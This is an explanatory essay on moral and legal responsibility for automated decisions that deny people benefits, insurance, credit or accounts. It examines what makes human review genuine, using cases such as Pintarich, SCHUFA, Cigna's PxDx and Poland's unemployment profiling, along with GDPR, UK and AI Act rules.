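# Human review and moral responsibility for automated decisions that deny people services

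## How an automated denial is made and who takes part in it

An automated denial is a computer system's decision or proposal to refuse, cut or withdraw a service. Benefit offices send these denials to people claiming disability or unemployment payments, health insurers to patients whose doctors have requested a treatment, lenders to loan applicants, and online platforms to users who are then locked out of their accounts. Often there is a person between the system and the applicant. This person may be a reviewer, whose job is to approve or change a proposed denial before it takes effect, or a messenger, who tells the applicant about a denial but has no power to change it.

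Officials once made these refusals themselves, with a good deal of discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch student-grants office before computers arrived in the mid-1960s. Its staff estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were doing, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. This was hardly a fair way to hand out grants, but it was clear who had turned a student down. The first computers mainly stored records and printed the officers' decisions. As they took over more of the work, the office had to formalise its criteria, and in agencies of this kind the system analysts and software designers eventually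 became the most important people.

### One denial from start to finish

In a hypothetical disability-benefit office, parliament has set the eligibility rule that the benefit goes to anyone who cannot walk 50 metres without stopping. A ministry team turned that rule into a specification, and a software company built a system to match. The system extracts the figures from the medical reports that claimants send in and sorts each claim into "pay" or "refuse". It proposes 2,400 refusals a month.

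One reviewer, who has the authority to change any refusal, sees 120 a day. At that pace, the month's refusals take twenty working days. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day with no breaks, the reviewer has three minutes and forty-five seconds for each.

A doctor wrote that a claimant can walk 20 metres, but the scan of the report was poor and the software read 200. The reviewer's screen showed the wrong figure beside a link to the scanned report, but the reviewer approved the refusal without opening the link. When the claimant rang, a telephone agent explained that she had not met the walking test. The agent could see the outcome and the recorded reason but could not change either. The claimant can still appeal, and an appeal officer who reads the doctor's report will probably reverse the refusal.

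Real agencies use software at different stages of a decision. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) discuss American unemployment insurance, where an adjudicator mainly asks whether claimants earned enough to qualify and whether they lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Software may only turn a scanned page into text, or it may summarise documents, flag a claim as suspected fraud, or draft a preliminary decision for an adjudicator to review. It may also settle the claim with no human review. Martin and colleagues rank these uses by their probable influence on the outcome and want safeguards to increase with that influence. This is sensible on average, but they rank text recognition as nearly harmless, and in the invented office a misread digit was enough to settle a claim.

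They also give a reason not to assume that human adjudicators are safer. An automated system in Michigan falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, and some reported fines as high as $100,000. But in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, nearly half of the denials in 2022 either rested on a human decision-maker's error or went out without proper notice. Because that figure combines two faults, it does not show the share of people whom officials wrongly turned away.

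Some institutions don't let anyone review the automated decision, even when a trained person has met the applicant. Australia did this with home care for older people in November 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. An assessor interviews the applicant using a structured questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, worth from about 10,700 to 78,100 dollars a year. The government removed the assessor's power to override the result, against expert advice. An error of one level can cost an applicant between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what had become of it.

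iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, has recommended changing the law so that assessors could override mistakes. Until the law changes, assessors have no say in the result after supplying the data, even though they know the applicant best.

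The chain also varies with the service. In public benefits, the rule is usually a published law, and a claimant who meets it has a right to the money. A health insurer writes many of its own coverage criteria, within the limits of law and contract. Its reviewer may be a nurse or a doctor, and the patient often hears of the denial from the person at their clinic who requested the treatment.

The philosopher Trystan Goetze describes the simplest kind of fully automated loan decision in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association). The lender's system gathers the applicant's details, obtains a credit report and decides based on the score. The lender chooses the cut-off, and nobody is owed a loan. A student may miss a special offer they qualify for because the form has no place to say they are a student. However, *Update to automated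 decision making guidance* (2026), from Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, cites a 2024 survey in which only 2 per cent of financial firms' automated decision-making uses were fully autonomous.

With online accounts, the order can change. A platform writes the rule into its terms of use, and the system may suspend a user before any employee has looked at the case. The user learns of the suspension from a standard notice rather than from a person. If the user appeals, whoever handles the appeal may be the first person involved in the case.

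### Deciding, approving and communicating

Deciding a case means reaching a conclusion about it. Approving a denial means giving the consent that the institution requires before the denial takes effect, and communicating it means telling the applicant. In the old Dutch grants office, a caseworker decided, a superior signed off, and the agency formally issued the result. Everyone could tell these acts apart because different people performed them, with different papers in front of them. A single click on a reviewer's screen may look like all three acts.

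The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that its sender had never read. Joseph Pintarich owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars in tax and interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest, roughly 335,000 dollars. An officer entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept 839,115.43 dollars, a sum described as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later waived only a small part of the interest. The officer testified that he had made no decision on the waiver, because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to grant it.

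Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest, because the officer had sent the letter without reaching any conclusion on the waiver. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their test as requiring both a "mental process" of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, comparing the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong contents, and signs it without checking. He argued that an agency should not be able to disown what its authorised officer has sent by pointing to what the officer was thinking. He added that the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

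The majority thought that such a mix-up was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted it, and his prediction looks more accurate. The same disagreement applies to the reviewer in the disability office, though the court was considering a concession rather than a refusal, and legal validity rather than blame. The reviewer pressed "approve". If he or she did so without forming a view about how far the claimant could walk, the majority's test suggests that the reviewer made no decision. On Kerr's approach, the office plainly refused the claimant, whatever the reviewer was thinking. One can accept both views and conclude that the office made a decision even though the person whose approval it recorded did not.

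Under Britain's *Social Security Act 1998*, a computer may make a benefit decision if it is one "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The officer is therefore responsible for running the computer, which is a different job from considering the claimant's case. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law-reform charity JUSTICE, recorded the Department for Work and Pensions as saying that it made no automated decisions and used automation only for rules-based processing steps. JUSTICE replied that automation was still causing significant errors in decisions. The department's distinction is hard to maintain when a processing step supplies the fact on which the rest of the decision depends, as when a computer misreads 20 as 200.

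A person can also approve a decision without making it, when they have no power to do anything else. Australia's disability-insurance agency promised in December 2025 that trained staff, "real people", would always approve participants' plans. *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*, in Dubbo Photo News, cited both that promise and a Guardian report of an internal briefing, which suggested that computers would generate the plans and staff would be unable to amend them. Both could be true if staff approved every plan but could not change any. In such nominal review, the institution records a person's consent, but that consent cannot affect the outcome. Genuine review requires a reviewer who has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result, and who uses them.

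### Four meanings of "responsible"

When the claimant asks who is responsible for the refusal, she could be asking who helped cause it (causal contribution), who can properly be asked to give reasons for it (answerability), who deserves blame for it (blameworthiness), or who must pay, repair the damage or face a sanction (liability). People confuse these because they often fall on the same person, but each can occur without the others.

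A clerk in the post room scanned the doctor's report on a worn-out machine, as instructed. The clerk did no more than help to cause the refusal. If a new head of the office started a week after the refusal, the claimant may properly demand reasons from them, even though they had no part in what happened, did nothing wrong and will pay nothing personally. If the office is insured against its own errors, the insurer may have to pay for the claimant's losses even though it never handled her file.

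Blame is the hardest kind of responsibility to separate from the others. A tester at the software company might have skipped the checks he was paid to run and then left the trade, even though the checks would not have caught this misreading. His neglect would not have caused the refusal, nobody could ask him for the office's reasons, and no rule would make him pay. He would still be to blame, but only for the neglect.

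Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. Goetze states them as having control over the actions that caused the outcome and being in a position to know what one was doing. With an automated decision, it may be that nobody meets either condition, because no person controlled the particular output and, with some systems, nobody could have predicted it. In a large organisation, the contributions may also be spread across so many people that each person's share is tiny. Scholars call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible though nobody meets the conditions.

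One response to the responsibility gap is to stop looking for someone to blame. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for software developers, under which they would pay for the harm their products cause even if they had done nothing wrong. Goetze thinks liability is at best a partial remedy and adds a duty to take responsibility, like that of a parent whose child has broken something. The parent may not have been able to prevent the damage but should still apologise, explain and help put it right. Goetze extends this duty to a system's developers and to the employees who deploy and maintain it. The comparison is appealing for the ministry team and the software company, but Goetze leaves open whether it applies to a telephone agent, who did not choose the system and cannot repair it.

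Control over a decision requires knowledge as well as authority. A human reviewer appears to close the gap because they are an identifiable person who can refuse consent, but three minutes and forty-five seconds gives them little time to learn about the case.

### Misapplied rules and unjust rules

The claimant's refusal was wrong by the office's own standard, because the rule entitled her to the benefit and somebody or something misapplied it. Suppose instead that Parliament had cut the distance from 50 metres to 10 to save money. The software correctly reads the doctor's figure as 20, the reviewer opens the report and checks it, and the office still refuses her. Every employee has now applied the rule accurately. Any complaint she has is against the rule itself, and an appeal officer who can only ask whether the office followed the rule has nothing to correct.

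*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) distinguishes original decisions, which set the rules, from derivative decisions, which carry them out. This distinction offers a way to trace responsibility in the two cases. In Alrawashdeh's example, an emergency nurse follows the hospital's guidelines and gives a young woman with chest pain low priority because patients of her age and sex rarely have heart trouble. The woman has a heart attack while waiting. Alrawashdeh argues that if the guidelines were flawed, responsibility goes back to the people who wrote them, provided that the nurse applied them correctly and was acting in a legitimate role.

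The first proviso matters for the misread report, because the office cannot shift responsibility back to Parliament when nobody followed the rule. The second matters a lot for the unjust rule, and people will disagree about it. Alrawashdeh says the nurse has done nothing wrong. That seems too quick if the nurse could see the patient getting worse and had some way to call a doctor.

Alrawashdeh admits that the two kinds of decision are not always made by different people. For example, Parliament did not settle whether a claimant who leans on a wall for a second counts as having stopped. The ministry's specification team had to decide, and in doing so it made a small part of the rule.

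The distinction is even less clear in the Australian aged-care system. According to the Hindustan Times article, experts estimated how much support different answers called for, and no public evidence shows that anyone tested the estimates against the care people actually needed. When the funding level is whatever the algorithm produces, it is hard to find an independent rule that the algorithm could have misapplied. The Ombudsman found that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. An assessor in this system could hardly tell whether a low result was a mistake or the policy.

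The claimant in the disability office has an easier case because the doctor's report is in the file. She can win her appeal without anyone settling what Parliament, the ministry, the software company, the reviewer and the telephone agent each owe her. That leaves open which of them is responsible, in which of the four senses, and for what.

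## What counts as genuine human review

The reviewer in the disability office had the authority to stop the refusal and a link to the document that would have justified stopping it, but the refusal still went out. Whether this counts as a review depends partly on what the office wanted a human reviewer to do.

### What the person is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles for people in automated systems. They criticize lawmakers for often requiring a human without deciding which role that person should fill. This matters because someone well suited to one role may be useless in another.

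The obvious role for a human reviewer is catching errors. The office needs a reviewer who reads the doctor's report itself, rather than the software's reading of it, and who knows that poor scans produce wrong figures. The reviewer doesn't have to speak to claimants or look at every case. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each file would get through 15 a day, or 300 of the month's 2,400 refusals. Checking one refusal in eight that carefully would probably reveal the problem with poor scans, and the office could then recheck every refusal that relied on a poor scan. But these checks wouldn't help a claimant with an unusual error in one of the other 2,100 files.

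Seeing what the rule left out requires a different kind of reviewer. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns, who works on computing and law at Oxford, defends human involvement by appeal to individual justice, the idea that an institution should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. Suppose a claimant can walk 60 metres without stopping but then has to lie down for the rest of the day. The software has her figures right, and under the 50-metre rule she gets nothing. Only a reviewer who may depart from the rule, or can refer her to someone who may, can help her. But an office that wants individual justice has to accept some inconsistency. This kind of discretion also allowed the Dutch grants office to give a girl less because she could sew.

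Institutions also need people to give reasons. Whoever does this must know what the refusal rested on, but they could come to the case afterwards if the office keeps good records. The telephone agent can read out the recorded reason but can't defend it. (Whether the law entitles the claimant to an explanation is a separate matter.)

Some people would object to a machine settling their claim even if it got the answer right, because nobody gave their situation any thought. A reviewer who checks figures out of sight does little for them. Respecting a claimant's dignity requires somebody to listen to her, preferably before the decision. That person should also have the power to change the result, since a sympathetic conversation with someone who can't may only add to the insult.

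Finally, an institution may want a person to absorb liability, so that there is somebody to sanction when the system fails. A reviewer in this role only has to be named on the record and doesn't need time, training or a link to the doctor's report.

### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps the results. One of his examples is a border police officer who receives a list of passengers an algorithm has picked from airline records. The officer can in theory ignore a name, but Wagner argues that in practice the officer searches everyone on the list, partly because the police use the searches to test the algorithm. The officer is personally liable for mistakes, while the software's developers are not. Wagner's evidence that officers never ignore a name comes from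 conversations with people who know the work, so his account is plausible but not based on measurement.

His evidence on partly self-driving cars is firmer. Drivers take around 10 seconds to regain basic control from the car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Legally requiring a driver to be present therefore does little in an emergency that lasts three seconds, though it gives people someone to blame for the crash.

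Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. The person has little time, is poorly qualified for the task, faces heavy liability if it goes wrong, and gets little support. They also have to adapt to the system rather than the other way round, lack relevant information, and either have no authority to change the result or hardly ever use it.

Heavy liability is a warning sign only when it is out of proportion to control, since surgeons carry heavy liability and nobody thinks they are rubber stamps. Wagner seems to accept this, because he wants people with more control to accept more liability. Rare disagreement also means little unless we know how many of the proposed refusals were wrong. If 1 per cent of the disability office's proposed refusals were wrong, a perfect reviewer would change about one of the day's 120.

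### Necessary steps and people who can intervene

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human roles by what would happen if the person did nothing. If the system would produce no decision, the person is a necessary step, which they compare to a gate. If the system would carry on by itself but the person could stop or change the result, they compare the person to a switch. The gate is usually called "human in the loop" and the switch "human on the loop", though people use both terms loosely.

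The disability reviewer must approve each refusal before it goes out. Suppose the office changed the software so that refusals went out at five o'clock unless the reviewer stopped them. The screen might look almost the same, but if the reviewer did nothing all afternoon, that afternoon's refusals would go out instead of being held.

Baum and Laux argue that the gate does not protect claimants better, because a person who must click for the process to run is part of that process and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. By their definition, an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so someone who merely clicks "approve" all day does not qualify. One person can hold both roles, though Baum and Laux would then add an independent overseer who looks for patterns across many decisions. The half-hour checks on one file in eight would be oversight of this kind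 if they took place after the refusals went out. They would then improve later decisions but would not stop the refusal being checked.

Baum and Laux are right that requiring a reviewer's approval before a decision takes effect guarantees very little. But what happens when the reviewer does nothing still matters to the claimant. If the office wants to cut off a benefit she already has, she keeps receiving it until the reviewer approves the cut. If she is a new applicant, an idle reviewer leaves her with neither the money nor a refusal she can appeal.

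They also ask whether the human could have reached the same judgment without the machine. The disability reviewer could have done so by opening the report. A reviewer who saw only the extracted figure could not have judged independently how far the claimant could walk, however long the review took.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

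Read literally, Article 22 might not cover a decision that a person approved with a single click. Baum and Laux think the wording invites this reading, and criticise it for that. Europe's data-protection authorities had already rejected the reading in 2017, when their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, advised that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Wagner took part of his test from that advice.

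In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had turned the applicant down. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which Baum and Laux cite, the court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation without knowing how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, would not have to explain it.

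Article 22 may therefore still apply to the score even if a lender's employee approves every refusal in person. The judgment leaves unclear how heavily the lender has to rely on the score. It would also extend more easily to a fraud score than to the disability office's misread 200, because copying a number off a page involves little evaluation.

The EU has not yet amended Article 22, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The member states announced their negotiating position on the wider package of data-protection changes in the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament will start only once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise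 simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### The British test

Britain inherited Article 22 and has now replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and turned a general prohibition with exceptions into a permission with safeguards. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This brings Wagner's quasi-automated decisions under the same rules as fully automated ones, as he urged in 2019.

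The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), published on 31 March, and it gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. A person should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
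- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The regulator expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person, so occasional spot-checks are not enough. Someone must be involved before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or merely entering the data does not count. Australia's aged-care assessors meet every applicant, but they would not count as meaningfully involved because they only enter the data.

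The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May, and Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported that final guidance would follow in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as "forthcoming", so the criteria still appear to be in draft. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

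### The five criteria in the disability office

Before the criteria apply, the office could argue, much as the Department for Work and Pensions did, that its software makes no decisions at all. This argument has some merit but would probably fail. The ICO's draft excludes systems that simply apply a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's payment system that rejects certain cards, and comparing a walking distance with 50 metres seems similar. But extracting the distance from a medical report involves analysing personal information.

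The review came at the right point, before the refusal took effect, but it's doubtful that the reviewer assessed the decision. He or she only read the software's figure and confirmed that 200 is more than 50.

**Being able to influence the outcome.** The review meets this criterion, at least for a short report, because the reviewer could have opened the link, seen "20" and stopped the refusal. If the doctor had written forty pages, three minutes and forty-five seconds might not have been enough time to do that.

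The office passes the test of discretion and authority because the reviewer could change any refusal. The result is less clear for the woman who can walk 60 metres and then has to lie down. The reviewer has authority to correct a refusal that breaks the rule, but may have no discretion to depart from the rule itself. The draft does not make clear which kind of discretion it requires.

Whether the office passes on training and qualifications depends on what it taught its reviewers. If they learned the walking test but nobody told them that the software misreads poor scans, they did not understand the software's limitations, and the office fails.

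**Taking the relevant data into account.** The clearest of the five failures is that the reviewer never opened the doctor's report, which was the best evidence of how far the claimant could walk.

The ICO doesn't specify how many failures are too many, but human involvement hardly seems meaningful when the reviewer looked only at the output under review. The refusal was probably a solely automated decision, although a person with full authority approved it. If the reviewer opened the next claimant's report and checked the figure, that decision may well have involved a human in the legal sense, and the two claimants would have different rights without knowing it.

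The ICO found the same unevenness among employers who use automated recruitment tools. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review them all, but studies the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37 per cent said that they automated rejections entirely. In hiring, then, the people the system turns down may be the least likely to get a human's attention. A benefit office that sends only its proposed refusals to a reviewer at least focuses human attention on the people it may turn down.

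The ICO's five criteria omit time, which comes first on Wagner's list. The ICO describes its criteria as non-exhaustive, and it mentions the pressure of high volumes in its recruitment findings. It would be better to include time explicitly, because a quota of 120 cases a day can leave reviewers too little time to use their authority and training.

If the refusal was solely automated, the office must give the claimant information about the decision, let her make representations, and, if she asks, provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Health information is also specially protected. An organisation can base a solely automated decision on it only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. Nominal review could therefore make a disability refusal unlawful, unless the office has legal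 authority to automate the decision.

### The AI Act and the American rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about oversight of the system rather than human involvement in each decision. Developers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

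The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and systems that lenders use to judge creditworthiness. For health insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing, so it may not cover an insurer's refusal of a particular treatment.

Baum and Laux think a well-implemented Article 14 could protect people better than Article 22 does. They may be right, but nobody can rely on Article 14 yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but on 29 June the EU adopted changes to the AI Act, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefits and credit.

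California's privacy regulator has a shorter test. Under its rules on automated decision-making technology, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that relies on the technology for significant decisions without such a person must tell people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover lending, housing, jobs, education and healthcare, but they apply only to businesses, so they wouldn't cover a public benefit office. Even if they did, the disability reviewer would fail the test because they ignored relevant information that was one click away.

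Several American states specify who must make the decision to deny health insurance coverage. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed doctor or another health professional competent in the clinical issues to deny coverage based on medical necessity. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally, using independent medical judgment. Texas goes further and bars automated systems from making an adverse determination, even in part.

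These laws generally leave insurers free to approve treatment automatically, which is reasonable because a mistaken denial can harm the patient's health, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. Requiring a clinician to review denials helps because he or she may notice an error in the file or see why a general guideline doesn't suit the patient. But a medical licence doesn't give a doctor more time per case, and a doctor who signs denials in batches isn't genuinely reviewing them.

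### Why a failed test does not settle blame

Most of these rules place duties on organisations. In Britain the duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use the personal data. When the ICO found managers rubber-stamping rejections, it told employers to change their processes or provide the safeguards, and it did not propose any penalty for the managers. The American insurance laws come closest to addressing the reviewer directly, since they prescribe what a clinician must consider, but they still mainly regulate the insurer.

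The legal status of a review can change even when the reviewer's conduct does not. The *Data Protection Act 2018*, which contains parallel rules for British law-enforcement bodies, allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to declare that a given arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. Article 22D gives ministers a matching power over other organisations. Such a declaration could make approving decisions without examining them count as meaningful review in law, but it could hardly make the reviewer less blameworthy.

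Suppose two reviewers approve the misread refusal without opening the report. One has three minutes and forty-five seconds for the case and has already asked the office for more time. The other has half an hour and spends it on the phone to a friend. Only the second reviewer is obviously open to blame, but both refusals fail the fifth criterion in the same way, and the office owes both claimants the same safeguards.

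## What reviewers do in practice

In the best-documented real case, reviewers spent far less than three minutes and forty-five seconds on each decision. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

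### Cigna's PxDx system

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it will cover each one. When a bill arrives, software checks the procedure and diagnosis against the list and pays automatically if they match. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, and the denial carries that doctor's signature.

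Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that fifty claims took ten seconds. An internal spreadsheet listed one medical director with 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022, which is about forty hours' work at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A doctor who signs fifty denials with one click may not have looked at any of them, so the average doesn't show that anyone spent a second on each claim.

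Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he probably could not have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The software may well have applied Cigna's list correctly. A doctor needed to look past the list, but the first one apparently never opened the file.

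Cigna (2023) called the press coverage a misrepresentation. It said that PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after the patient has had the treatment, so nobody goes without care. It also said that patients who used a doctor in its network shouldn't receive a bill. In a longer reply, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, and that its medical directors do review those whose codes don't match.

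Most of this can be true without answering the main complaint. The 94 per cent are claims that the software paid with no doctor involved, so the figure doesn't measure how carefully doctors handled the other 6 per cent. Accounts of how they handled those claims directly conflict. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Unlike some of ProPublica's other sources, Muney was named, and he was defending the system when he said this. He thought manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more doctors.

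Former Cigna executives said that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so the company had often paid the claims. PxDx made denials cheap. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving roughly $2.4 million. That saving, about $135 a claim, would hardly have justified paying a doctor to read each file.

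Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna had promised in its plans that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and it argued that it kept this promise when it used PxDx because doctors issued the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plan's wording doesn't allow an algorithm to make the decision while a doctor merely "pushes the button".

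The ruling lets part of the case go forward but does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. At that stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, including the 1.2-second figure. The judge did consider evidence on whether PxDx had been used for three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. He found that it had not.

Cigna filed its formal answer that May (Cigna, 2025). By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two remaining plaintiffs proposed to file their arguments for a class action on 29 October 2026, and the court's existing schedule puts the trial in November 2027.

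### Poland's unemployment profiles

ProPublica could count how many claims Cigna's doctors denied, but not how often a doctor looked at a proposed denial and decided to pay. Poland's Ministry of Labour published a comparable figure for a computer system that, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, job centres used from 2014 to 2019. Few other systems have such a clear record of what staff did with the computer's proposals.

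The software sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest after an interview. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 per cent of people were placed in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. Profile III worked much like a denial, because it shut people out of the regular programmes and job centres seldom ran the few still open to them.

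Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, or about one in 170, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so the low rate can't be due only to counsellors not knowing how.

The software made it unpleasant to disagree. Counsellors could accept the computer's profile without giving a reason, but to change it they had to type in a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. They also saw a warning in green that the system recorded every change. Counsellors had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. A year later, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most ten seconds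 for each of the 24 questions, or fifteen if we exclude those the software answered.

But the 0.58 per cent also leaves out a good deal of human judgment. The interview questions sounded open-ended, but the counsellor had to pick from a fixed list of answers that the unemployed person never saw. Homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers to a question about what made it difficult to find work. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Niklas found that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, while many others treated the computer as the decision-maker.

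A counsellor who knew which answers led to which profile could therefore get the result they wanted without pressing the button whose use the ministry counted. This makes it hard to say that the computer was really in charge. It also means that counsellors' discretion left no trace, and they didn't always use it in the unemployed person's favour. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported that people had no right to challenge the result or demand that a human intervene.

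### Medicare's WISeR pilot

A current American pilot lets technology companies use AI to screen requests for treatment, but requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse. The pilot is part of Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. Medicare's traditional version has rarely required doctors to seek approval before treating someone. In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began testing such approvals in six states under the name WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers a short list of services, including skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators.

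That rule alone would not have stopped PxDx, because licensed doctors signed Cigna's denials. The way CMS pays the companies is more worrying. Each receives a share of the spending its reviews avert, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. A company therefore gains from refusals, even if the clinician who signs them is on a fixed salary. Cigna, by contrast, says that savings from PxDx go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. However, ProPublica reported that the directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

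Approval rates from WISeR will need careful interpretation. A company might approve nearly every request because it is restrained, or because doctors have stopped asking for treatments they expect it to refuse. The rate also depends on whether one counts requests or patients, since doctors may resubmit a refused request.

### What an override rate can show

Rare disagreement, one of Wagner's signs of quasi-automation, can also mean the software is accurate. Three versions of the disability office show how much the override rate leaves out. In each, the reviewer changes 24 of the month's 2,400 proposed refusals, or 1 per cent.

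| Office | Wrong refusals proposed | What the reviewer changes | Wrong refusals that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 24 wrong refusals | 0 |
| B | 240 | 24 wrong refusals | 216 |
| C | 240 | 24 correct refusals | 240 |

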